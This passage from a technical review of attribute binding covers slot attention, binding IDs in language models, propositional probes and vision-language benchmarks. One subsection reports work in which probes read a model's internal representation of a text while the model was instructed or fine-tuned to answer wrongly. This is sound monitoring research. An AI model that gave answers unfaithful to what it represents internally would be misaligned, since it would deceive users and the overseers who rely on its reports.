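The score collapses when the distance limit is short, mostly because the predicted positions are imprecise. The paper lists every prediction for one crowded scene of ten objects. After three rounds, nine of the ten have all four attributes right, and all ten are within 0.7 of the true position. Nine would count as correct with a limit of 1, four with 0.5 (a fifth is almost exactly on the limit), and none with 0.25. The score for this scene falls from 90% to zero even though the predictions group the attributes the same way at every limit.

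The tenth prediction is more interesting for binding. The object is a small purple rubber sphere, but the model predicts a cyan one. The nearest object, one unit away, is a small cyan rubber cube, so the error resembles an illusory conjunction, in which the colour of one object moves to another. A fourth round of attention corrects it. One error in a hand-picked image may be a coincidence, since a random wrong colour would be cyan one time in seven. Average precision treats this error the same as any other wrong colour. Counting how often a wrong attribute belongs to a neighbouring object would show how many errors are failures of binding.

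Locatello and colleagues found that mistakes become more common with more objects, and that using five rounds instead of three significantly improves results in crowded scenes. They suggest that the slots have more trouble separating objects in such scenes, which should also produce merged slots.

### COAT: adding and subtracting objects

All of these methods require slots. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, proposed a test that also works on models without them. It uses four scenes. Scene *B* is scene *A* with some objects added, and *D* is *C* with the same objects added in the same places. (These letters are the paper's and have nothing to do with the swap pair.) If a representation combines objects by addition, its vectors should satisfy

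*z*(*B*) − *z*(*A*) + *z*(*C*) ≈ *z*(*D*)

The COAT score is 1 minus the ratio of the remaining error to the average error when random scenes replace *D*. A perfect match scores 100%. For slot models, Xie and colleagues first align the slots across the four scenes.

Raw pixels also satisfy the equation if the objects don't overlap, because adding an object changes only the pixels it covers. Xie and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 test cases with strong occlusion and used the pixel score as a baseline. Pixels score 75.5% on these cases instead of 97.2%.

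A model could also pass by ignoring most of the scene. To rule this out, the test compares *D* with hard distractors. In some, an object is missing or replaced, or has a different colour, material, shape or size. Another is the ghostly image produced by doing the arithmetic on pixels. A model gets a COAT score only if the equation fits *D* better than each type of distractor significantly more than half the time. With 1,600 cases and the paper's significance level of 0.005, a better fit in about 53% of them is enough, which is a low bar.

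| Representation | ARI of masks | COAT, strong occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | none | 75.5% |
| Slot Attention | 95.5% | 48.6% |
| Slot Attention, duplicate slots removed | 95.5% | 60.7% |
| Slot Attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 95.5% | 77.1% |
| IODINE, an earlier slot model | 92.2% | 47.5% |
| Two autoencoders without slots | none | failed the distractor test |
| MoCo v2, without slots or a decoder | none | failed the distractor test |

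Slot Attention separates objects well, with an ARI of 95.5%, but scores far below the pixels. Xie and colleagues found that it often assigns two slots to the same object, which its ARI doesn't reveal. It also has "invisible" slots, which contribute nothing to the reconstructed image but have varying contents that disturb the arithmetic. After the researchers removed the duplicate and invisible slots, the model narrowly beat the pixels. However, they needed the decoder's masks to find the invisible slots, so a system that received only the slots could not have found them.

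In a second version of the test, which compares only the directions of the changes, MoCo v2 passed the distractors but scored 14.1%, while pixels scored 36.3%. So the models without slots did no better, and Slot Attention's redundancy is not a reason to prefer them.

COAT has a serious gap as a test of binding, because a representation with no binding at all could beat every model in the table. With the additive bag of attributes, adding a red cube to any scene adds *u*(red) + *u*(cube), so the equation holds exactly and the bag scores 100%. The bag also rejects every distractor with a missing object or a changed attribute, because either difference alters the attribute counts. Its response to the ghostly image depends on how the encoder counts attributes in such a picture.

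The usual swap control would close this gap. None of the listed distractors swaps attributes between objects, so one could add a version of *D* in which two objects have swapped colours. A bag of attributes would fit the swapped scene exactly as well as the true one, so it would fail the distractor test.

### Slots on photographs

Slots rarely fit objects in photographs as neatly as they do in CLEVR. One cause is that most methods use the same number of slots for every image, a problem that *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses. QASA starts with up to 33 slots on COCO and, during training, favours those whose attention is concentrated on patches where they have a larger share of the attention than any other slot. This measure can show that a slot covers a distinct set of patches, but not that those patches make up one object.

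In QASA, the slot that best fits each COCO object has an average overlap of 36.7% with it, higher than for any other method in the comparison. Overlap is the area the slot and object share divided by the total area they cover. A slot would score about 37% if it lay inside the object and covered 37% of it, or if it covered the whole object plus other things with 1.7 times the object's area. Many slots on photographs must therefore cover only part of an object or merge it with other things.

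To find out what the slots contain, Ouyang and colleagues froze them and trained a small network to predict each object's category, out of 80, and its centre coordinates. They assigned slots to objects with a single Hungarian match based on the sum of both errors. They ran earlier methods under the same conditions because, they note, studies share no common protocol and many skip this prediction task.

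| Method | Category accuracy | Variance explained, horizontal position | Variance explained, vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT (2024) | 45.9% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| AdaSlot (2024) | 49.3% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| QASA, transformer decoder | 59.6% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| QASA, simpler decoder | 58.9% | 74.0% | 76.7% |

The single match prevents an object's category and position from being matched to different slots. However, the table doesn't show how often both are right for the *same* object. Suppose a photograph has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, while the slots contain "cat, left" and "dog, right". If coordinates run from 0 to 1, a confident wrong category will usually add much more to the matching error than a wrong position. The slots will then be matched to objects by category, so category accuracy will be 100% and the binding error will look like poor localisation.

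Spare slots may also raise category accuracy. If an image has one object and any of 33 slots can be matched to it, at least one slot would have the right category 34% of the time by random guessing, compared with 8% for seven slots. The released version of SPOT uses seven slots on COCO, so some of QASA's lead in category accuracy could come from having more candidates. The average precision score for CLEVR guards against this by penalising unmatched predictions. Matching by mask would too, because the match wouldn't depend on the predicted category.

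### Video and world models

In video, a slot also has to stay with the same object from frame to frame. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, study slot swapping, in which a slot switches from one object to another. This differs from swapping attributes. If two slots exchange a red ball and a blue cube, each slot still pairs colour with shape correctly but no longer holds the same object as before.

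Tran and colleagues trace part of the problem to the averaging in step 4. Suppose a ball disappears behind a wall, and its slot's share drops to 5% at every location. Dividing by the slot's total share turns these weak shares into weights that add up to 1, so the slot receives the average of the whole frame at full strength and may switch to another object. As a remedy, they multiply each weight by the square root of the original share, which shrinks this slot's update to about 22% of its former size.

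They also give each slot two vectors, a local state for how the object looks in the current frame and an identity state that should change slowly. Earlier methods use one vector for both, but that vector has to change with the object's appearance to reconstruct each frame and stay the same to track the object.

Calculating the adjusted Rand index (ARI) over the whole video at once detects slot swapping. If two slots with perfect masks trade equal-sized objects halfway through a video, ARI is 100% for each frame alone but about 0 for the whole video, because each slot covers each object for half the video. On YouTube videos, the new model's whole-video ARI was 55.0%, against 46.0% for the best earlier method. On MOVi-D, a set of crowded synthetic videos, changing only the averaging step raised the score from 37.7% to 48.7%.

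A slot-based world model also predicts the slots of future frames. Tran and colleagues use SlotFormer, a transformer that takes the slots of several frames, predicts the next set, and then continues from its own predictions. They trained it on frozen slots from three models and scored the masks of the predicted frames. ARI was 37.9% and 46.6% with slots from two earlier methods and 66.6% with the new identity states. They credit the stability of the identity state, but the local states scored 66.5%, so the gain must come mostly from something both kinds of state share.

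These scores, too, measure only masks. The study also probes the contents of individual slots, but it scores predictions of an object's class (28.4% correct with the local state) separately from predictions of its bounding box (an average overlap of 52.1%).

A pair of videos could test both kinds of swap. In the first, a red ball and a blue cube pass each other behind a screen. The second has the same movements with a blue ball and a red cube. The researcher matches slots to objects before the objects disappear, keeps that match, and reads colour, shape and position from each slot after the objects reappear.

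| Contents of the ball's slot after the screen, first video | What happened |
|---|---|
| Red, ball, at the ball's position | The slot kept the object and its attributes together |
| Blue, cube, at the cube's position | The slot moved to the other object, with its attributes correctly paired |
| Blue, ball, at the ball's position | The slot followed the object but took the other one's colour |

The same readings from a world model's predicted slots would show whether it keeps the attributes together while no frame shows them.

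## Language models: moving an attribute from one entity to another

The texts "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." and "Alice lives in Rome. Bob lives in Paris." contain the same words in a different order, so they form a swap pair. Swap pairs are easier to make with text than with images, because a researcher doesn't have to equalise the areas of objects or keep one object from hiding another. Each name and city also has its own tokens, so the researcher knows which vectors to examine. Because a language model can answer questions about a text, the researcher can edit the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" and see whether the model then places Alice in Rome. The edits to CLIP's scene vectors were checked only by inspecting the edited vector.

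In the language models discussed here, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. If "Alice" comes before "Paris", the vector for "Paris" can therefore contain "Alice", but not the reverse. The two obvious ways for the model to record the pairing are to store the name in the city's vector or to give the name and the city matching tags.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use tags, which they call binding IDs. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part for the word, *f*, and a part for its tag:

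*z*(Alice) = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁  and  *z*(Paris) = *f*(Paris) + *c*₁

*z*(Bob) = *f*(Bob) + *b*₂  and  *z*(Rome) = *f*(Rome) + *c*₂

The tags *b*₁ and *c*₁ can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match. When the question is about Alice, the model retrieves the city whose tag matches hers.

The main experiments used LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with about 30 billion weights, and texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France." The model had to name the city, so it had to recall that Paris is the capital of France.

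In one experiment, the researchers replaced the vectors for France at every layer with those for the first country in a text about two other people, without recomputing the rest of the text. If a country's vectors contained its resident's name, the new country would still be linked to the person from the other text, and the model would have no answer for Alice. Instead, the model answered the question about Alice with the new country's capital. When the researchers also replaced Alice's vectors with the vectors for the person from the other text, the model paired that person with the new country and, when asked about Alice, gave roughly equal probabilities to all the options. A name and a country can therefore match even if they come from different texts, provided that each came first in its own text.

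Another experiment changed the tokens' apparent positions without changing their vectors, which is possible because LLaMA uses position only when attention compares two tokens. Exchanging the names' positions had almost no effect on the model's answers, but should have reversed them if the model used position to pair names with countries at the time of the question. Giving a country a later position made the model somewhat more likely to answer with it, whoever the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a separate bias.

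They call this result position independence, but it doesn't rule out a tag that means "first in the list". The model computed Alice's vector while she was still first, so her tag could still mark her as first after the move.

### Swapping the tags

To edit a tag, a researcher must first separate it from the word. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the vectors for the second country and the first. Since any country could come in either place, the word parts cancel, leaving Δ = *c*₂ − *c*₁. Adding this difference to one attribute and subtracting it from the other swaps their tags:

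*z*(Paris) + Δ = *f*(Paris) + *c*₂

*z*(Rome) − Δ = *f*(Rome) + *c*₁

Alice's tag now matches Rome and Bob's matches Paris. Swapping the names' tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both the names' and the cities' tags should restore the original answers. The table shows how often the model still ranked the original answer first, for questions about the first person and about the second.

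| Tags swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| Names | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Scores of 0% to 3% mean that the model reliably preferred the other person's city. If the edit had only destroyed the pairing, the score would be near 50%, or chance. Damage also makes the recovery in the last row hard to explain, since two damaging edits would be unlikely to undo each other.

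Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the size of the edit can't explain the reversal. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses.

The edit shows that later layers use these particular directions when the model answers, whereas a probe could only have shown that the vectors contain the pairing. However, the score compares only the answers that appear in the text, after correcting for the model's general preference for earlier or later ones, so it doesn't show that the other person's city became the model's most likely next word.

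The changed pairing also affected answers that required further reasoning. A harder task gave LLaMA-65b a text describing where two people lived, followed by a question that added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and then asked which colour one of them liked. The model gave the original answer 73% to 79% of the time without edits, 24% to 28% after either swap, and 71% to 77% after both swaps.

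### How far the tags transfer

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the edits were more effective in larger models. They also tested whether tags from one task work in another. In texts about three people, they removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about 33%, the level expected from guessing. They then added differences measured on other tasks.

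| Source of the tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| A sentence listing all names, then all countries | 87% |
| Favourite foods | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |
| No tags added | 30% |

Tags that link colours with shapes can therefore link people with countries. The second row shows that the tags do more than mark words that appear close together. But every task presents its items in order, so tags for "first", "second" and "third" would also transfer well.

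The tags don't seem to be a fixed set of labels. In LLaMA-13b, the researchers mixed tags in different proportions and used the mixtures to tag two people and their countries. When the mixtures were close together, the model confused the pairs and scored about 50%. When they were far enough apart, the model usually answered correctly, even with mixtures well outside the range of the original tags.

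In one task, Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, used direct storage instead. The researchers gave it two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced only the vectors at the end of each option with those from a text in which the labels were swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of label, although the words there were the same. If those vectors had contained only the options' meanings and tags, replacing them would have changed nothing. They must have contained the labels too, so a search for matching tags would have missed this pairing.

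### Propositional probes

Swapping tags shows that a model uses them, but it doesn't produce a list of what the text says. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a decoder that outputs propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). It works in three steps:

1. Separate linear probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Each probe reports a value, such as "Laos", or nothing.
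2. For every country, occupation and food, the decoder measures how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
3. It attaches the value to the best-matching name and outputs the proposition.

The second step requires knowing which directions hold the tags. A classifier trained on matched pairs would learn only the tags in its training texts, so the researchers used the model's own answers instead. They took a text about two people and moved each pair of tags to its midpoint, which erased the pairing and left the model guessing. They then considered a small change *x* to the first name's vector and *y* to the first attribute's, with opposite changes to the second name and attribute. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of the correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises if *x* and *y* act as matching tags. The second derivatives

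*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

form a matrix that records how strongly each direction in a name matches each direction in an attribute. The researchers kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120, which they call the binding subspace, and measured the match between tokens *s* and *t* as

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *z*ₜ

where *U* contains the 50 directions and *S* their strengths. This is a dot product that ignores the rest of each vector and gives the strongest directions the most weight.

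They tested the method on Tulu-2-13b, using texts that give a country, an occupation and a food for each of two people, six propositions in all. They trained the probes only on simple template sentences. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the facts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. The first three rows of the table show how often the output contained exactly the right six propositions. The remaining rows show how often each attribute probe found exactly the right values.

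| Method | Templates | English stories | Spanish stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Propositional probes | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Same probes, random subspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Names only | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| Countries only | 99% | 92% | 88% |
| Occupations only | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Foods only | 100% | 85% | 58% |

On the templates, the attribute probes are right at least 99% of the time, but the decoder never gets a whole text right when it uses a random subspace. Nearly perfect attribute decoding therefore does not show whether the decoder pairs each attribute with the right entity.

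Feng and colleagues note that random guessing would score near zero. A representation that recorded the right names and attributes, but not which belonged together, would leave two possible pairings each for countries, occupations and foods. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so without binding the probes would be expected to score at most 12.5%. They score far above that on templates and English stories.

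Much of the loss in the Spanish result comes from the attribute probes, although 26% looks closer to the ceiling. The decoder can get a whole text right only if it has the right foods, and the food probe finds those in only 58% of the Spanish stories. So when all the values are right, the pairing must also be right at least 26/58, or 45%, of the time. The same calculation for the English stories gives at least 55/85, or 65%.

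The Jaccard index, a more forgiving measure, is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the true list combined. The probes score 99%, 90% and 78% on the three sets, compared with 100%, 98% and 78% for asking the model. With a random subspace, they score 33%, 32% and 29%. A decoder that always attached both countries to one person, and did the same with occupations and foods, would get three of six propositions right and score 3/9, or 33%. This would also explain why the probes with a random subspace never get a whole text right, even though guessing the pairings would sometimes succeed.

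### A subspace that works only where it was trained

Feng and colleagues compared their method with Distributed Alignment Search, which uses training to find a subspace where exchanging the contents of two tokens reverses the model's answers. The search succeeded on texts about two people, but the subspace it found could not swap the second and third people in texts about three. When the propositional probes used a 50-dimensional version, they got no template text entirely right, and their Jaccard index was 35%, about the same as with a random subspace.

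A successful swap therefore doesn't guarantee that a subspace represents binding in general. Training can find directions that reverse the answers in one kind of text without finding the tags that the model uses elsewhere. The subspace from the second derivatives also came from texts about two people, but it did better, allowing all three possible swaps in texts about three people.

When the researchers used that subspace to measure similarity in a text about three people, it didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping their tags worked. They suggest that the subspace may contain irrelevant directions or capture the tags incompletely. They also found that it partly captures the order of names and attributes, which supports the idea that the tags record places in a list.

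### When the probes and the answers disagree

Feng and colleagues then tried to make the model answer wrongly while the text stayed correct. In one test, they began each prompt with "Always answer the opposite." In another, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts.

| Test | Asking: all six right | Probes: all six right | Asking: Jaccard index | Probes: Jaccard index |
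|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" instruction, templates | 7% | 98% | 49% | 99% |
| "Opposite" instruction, English stories | 4% | 55% | 48% | 90% |
| "Opposite" instruction, Spanish stories | 6% | 24% | 51% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned to answer wrongly, Spanish stories | 0% | 9% | 0% | 68% |

The researchers conclude that the model can represent a text faithfully even when its answers are unfaithful. The results support this for pairings, but the instruction is a mild test. A model needs the correct answer to work out its opposite, so a wrong answer may come from following the instruction rather than misrepresenting the text.

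Fine-tuning is a stronger test because the model learned to give wrong answers without an instruction in the prompt. The probes still recovered many of the propositions, but the share of texts they got entirely right fell from 26% to 9%. So the training seems to have changed both the answers and some of what the probes read.

A third test used text that stated the genders of two people with different occupations. The researchers either asked the model for the gender of one of them or used a probe to measure which gender's tag best matched the occupation. Both methods did worse when the text contradicted gender stereotypes, though the probe was less affected. Some of the bias may therefore enter while the model pairs genders with occupations, in which case a probe will reproduce it.

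### Retrieval from longer lists

The experiments on binding IDs used two or three people. In longer lists, matching by place becomes less reliable, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They distinguished three signals by copying a vector between two texts that contain the same names and foods:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
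|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source of the copied vector | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They copied the vector for the last token of the question, where the model gathers the information it needs to answer. The new answer shows which signal the vector carried:

| Signal in the copied vector | Answer about the original text |
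|---|---|
| Positional: "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical: "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answers for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the model had recorded their position only imprecisely. This helps explain the earlier results, because in a list of two people everyone is either first or last.

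The order in which the model reads words helps determine which other signal it uses instead. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves, the vector for "tea" can contain "Tim", so the model can use the lexical signal to find "tea". If the question is who loves tea, the vector for "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" with "tea" and follow it when the question mentions tea.

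The copied vector might have contained the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an answer that was missing from the original text. The model did not give that answer when they copied the vector just before retrieval, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later. This suggests that the earlier vector held a pointer, which can't retrieve a word that is absent from the text.

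They combined the signals in a formula that gives the answer in group *i* a score of

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos *N*(*i*; *i*_P, σ²) + *w*_lex [*i* = *i*_L] + *w*_ref [*i* = *i*_R]

The subscripts P, L and R mark the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point. *N* is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights can also vary with the place. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of the model gemma-2-2b-it, where 1 means identical.

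A rule that always picks the group indicated by position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. That rule puts all its probability on one group. By the paper's figures, a bell curve for position, which spreads probability to nearby groups, averages about 0.76 without the other two signals. Much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 therefore comes from spreading the probability.

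These tests also deliberately make the signals disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all support the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned the positional signal with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both supported. A weak positional signal in the middle of a list therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the pairing. A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because changing one signal may have little effect while the others still support the original answer.

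Longer texts make retrieval harder. With up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. The researchers suggest this may explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

In all these texts, the facts stay the same. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which operations change the contents of a set of boxes. Its probes of Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents in the final token's vector. A model might still work out the contents of one box when a question requires it, but binding tags for a fixed list don't explain how.

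### How training produces the mechanism

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words, with new pairings each time, so a model could not learn that a particular name usually goes with a particular attribute.

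The test for binding IDs used two average vectors at the last token, one over many questions about the first entity and one over many questions about the second. Replacing one average with the other should make the model give the other entity's attribute. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed in this way. The averages were estimated on half of the entities and tested on the other half.

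The flip rate was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when every token had only one of these roles in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and near 100% with all larger vocabularies. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data encourages models to use general tags. The 44% result is less clear evidence for this because they reversed the roles for the test, so the rate may be low partly because the model handled the unfamiliar sequences badly.

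Accuracy alone didn't reveal which mechanism a model used. In a related pattern-copying task, a model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens generalised well with a flip rate of only 5%. With much more training, the flip rate rose sharply, although the model could already do the task.

The researchers also trained a plain network without attention, which received the whole sequence as one long vector. It also had a 100% flip rate on the binding task, so attention isn't necessary for passing this test. But the test may not require matching tags. The attribute is always the second or fourth token, so the edited vector could mean "answer with the fourth token". Replacing it would then change the answer even if the entity and its attribute shared no tag.

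Another of their tests supports this interpretation in the transformer. They swapped the order of the two pairs but kept the pairings and the question the same, so the correct answer did not change. Copying the output of certain attention heads from one version to the other shifted the model towards the wrong attribute, the one now in the correct attribute's former position. These heads carried the pair's position, which is enough to retrieve an attribute when the format is fixed.

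An edit can therefore prove that a vector controls an answer without showing what the vector represents. Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps are more informative about what the vectors represent because the swaps edited the vectors for the names and countries themselves. Swapping either set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them, which suggests that the answer depends on whether the two tags match.

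### Tags that link pictures with text

A vision-language model has to link words to parts of a picture as well as to other words. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi tested whether binding IDs provide this link in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The picture might show a green sphere and a red cube, while the text places item P in the green object and item I in the red one. When asked what the sphere contains, the model must use the picture to connect "sphere" with "green" and the text to connect "green" with item P.

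The researchers first replaced the patch tokens of one object with those of an object from another picture. When a yellow cone replaced the green sphere, the model assigned the sphere's item to the cone, although the text mentioned no yellow object. The link therefore no longer depended on matching colours between the picture and the text.

They then used other shapes, colours and items to estimate the average differences between tags, and swapped the tags as Feng and Steinhardt had. The table shows how often the model preferred the original item.

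| Tags swapped | Question about the first object | Question about the second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Objects in the picture | 0% | 5% |
| Items in the text | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words in the text | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% |

Random vectors left every score at 100%. Swapping the colour words' tags had no effect, as Saravanan and colleagues had predicted. The object and the item still have matching tags after that edit, so the model can link them directly.

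These scores also compare only the items mentioned in the text. In the unedited model, the average log probability of the correct item was about −9.3 to −9.7, which corresponds to a probability below one in ten thousand. The model therefore reliably preferred one answer to the other, but it was very unlikely to produce either in the form the researchers scored.

The objects also had fixed places in the picture, so the difference between their tags could include the difference between those places, just as the tags for Alice and Bob could include their order. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), by Assouel, Campbell and Webb, presents evidence that location is the tag. It describes one kind of attention head that finds the location of the object in question and another that uses that location to retrieve the object's attributes. To find the colour of the square in scene A, the model would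 first locate the square on the left, then retrieve red from there.

This is the code that stores attributes by location, and attention heads do what an attention probe does for a researcher. It also suggests a way to distinguish location tags from object tags. A researcher could estimate the tag difference from pictures with the objects side by side, then apply it to pictures with one object above the other. The edit should still swap the objects' items if the tags follow the objects, but it should stop working if the tags stand for "left" and "right".

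## Behaviour: whether models use the bindings they encode

Swapping tags changed the models' answers, so those models must use the pairing of attributes with objects. Researchers can't edit the activations of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so most behavioural tests show a model a picture and score its answer. If the scenes rule out shortcuts and the model is reliably right, it must both encode the pairing and use it, whereas a probe can only establish that the pairing can be decoded from the model's activations.

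Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Campbell and colleagues made 200 puzzles, each with three pairs of coloured shapes. With all the shapes in one image, Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed every colour and shape correctly, but it was right only 81% of the time when asked for one attribute of one object. GPT-4o scored 97% on the lists and 86% on the single questions. The lists show that these models can pair colours with shapes, despite their errors on the single questions. The models may have picked out the wrong object on the single questions, or listing the objects one at a time may have helped them.

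### Choosing between swapped captions

The best-known tests give a model an image and two captions with the same words combined differently. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced the ARO benchmark. For its attribution test, they cropped labelled photographs to show two objects and swapped the objects' attributes in the caption. For a photograph of a crouching cat beside an open door, the wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door".

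On 28,748 such cases, CLIP was right 62% of the time. Three other models trained on images and captions did better, with 73% for Flava, 87% for X-VLM and 88% for BLIP. A model that encoded only a bag of attributes would score 50%.

Another ARO test swaps the two sides of a relation, as in "the grass is eating the horse". A bag-of-words model can't distinguish the two captions, so it would be right half the time. Flava scored 25%, so it must be sensitive to word order but usually prefers the swapped caption.

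Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explain why earlier evaluations missed these failures. The standard test was retrieval, in which a model finds the right caption for an image among thousands, and this rarely requires knowing which words go together. Most models lost little accuracy when the researchers shuffled the words in every caption.

Winoground, another benchmark from 2022, has 400 hand-made cases, each with two images and two captions that use the same words. On its strictest measure, a model passes a case only if it scores both correct image-caption pairings above both wrong ones. Random scoring would pass one case in six, and a model that ignored word order would pass none, because it would score the two captions the same. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept Winoground as evidence that models handle such combinations badly, but note that its cases also involve pragmatics and world knowledge.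 This leaves few cases for any one skill, and a score based on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Captions that give away the answer

A system could score well above 50% on ARO without binding attributes to objects, by always choosing the more plausible caption. For example, it could reject "the open cat and the crouched door" without using the photograph. Lewis and colleagues (*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, 2022) credit Hsieh and colleagues with showing that several benchmarks have this flaw.

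Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to fix that problem by using wrong captions that are fluent and sensible. The fix may be incomplete, because the correct caption is still more likely in the text that models learn from, as Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*.

SugarCrepe also mixes tests that need binding with tests that don't. Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP scores 80% when the wrong caption replaces something in the correct one, 73% when it adds something, and 62% when it swaps words. A bag-of-words model can pass the first two tests because the wrong caption mentions something that isn't in the image, so an average over all three would hide much of CLIP's weakness on swaps.

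The plausibility shortcut can only raise scores. BLIP's 88% on ARO may be partly due to it, while CLIP's 62% is low even with the shortcut. Running the test without images would show how well a model can score from the captions alone. Winoground avoids the problem because each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other.

### Five labels for two objects

Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP on computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, for which any colour is plausible. For a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, CLIP might have to choose among "red cube", the swapped labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and two labels drawn at random. It chose correctly for 92% of scenes with one object but only 31% of scenes with two.

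Guessing among all the labels gives 20% accuracy. A model that encodes only a bag of attributes can usually rule out the random labels and guess among the other three, which gives about 33%. CLIP did about as well as such a model. Its errors are also consistent with a bag of attributes, since 98% of them had either the colour or the shape right.

When Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on some combinations of colour and shape, its accuracy rose to 87% on training scenes and fell to 0.25% on held-out ones. This is far worse than guessing, and the data split may explain it. The held-out objects are cubes in four colours and cylinders in the other four. If a test scene has a red cube and a blue cylinder, the swapped labels are "red cylinder" and "blue cube". Both were correct labels in training, but the correct label for this scene, "red cube", never was. If both objects in every test scene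 come from the held-out list, at least one swapped label is familiar from training in 15 of the 16 possible scenes. A model that scores familiar labels higher will nearly always be wrong, whether or not it encodes the pairing.

Pearson and colleagues added cones and two more models to the test. ViLT processes image patches and words together in one transformer, and Diffusion Classifier uses an image generator to score labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations.

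| Model | Three labels, no deliberate swaps | Five labels, two swapped | Five labels, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| CLIP | 70% | 34% | 23% |
| ViLT | 67% | 29% | 83% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 58% | 39% | 73% |

Without fine-tuning, all three models score close to what a bag could reach once the swapped labels are included. Fine-tuned ViLT does far better, so a model can learn to pass this test even on new combinations. In ViLT, words can attend to individual image patches, while CLIP compares a finished image vector with a finished text vector. This may explain the difference, although the models also differ in other ways.

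### Search, counting and description

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on crowded scenes. (A fifth model, LLaVA-1.5, did very poorly.) In the visual search test, accuracy fell as more distractors shared the target's colour or shape, even though the prompts told the models to describe every object before answering.

Search accuracy needs to be scored separately for scenes with and without the target, because a single figure can mislead. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) notes that simpler models often answer "false" by default. A model that always answered "false" would score 100% on scenes without the target and 0% on scenes with it.

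In the counting test, accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between the objects' representations. The models probably failed to keep the objects separate or lost track of which ones they had counted. Pairing colours with the wrong shapes can't explain the errors on identical objects, because swapping colours among identical red squares changes nothing.

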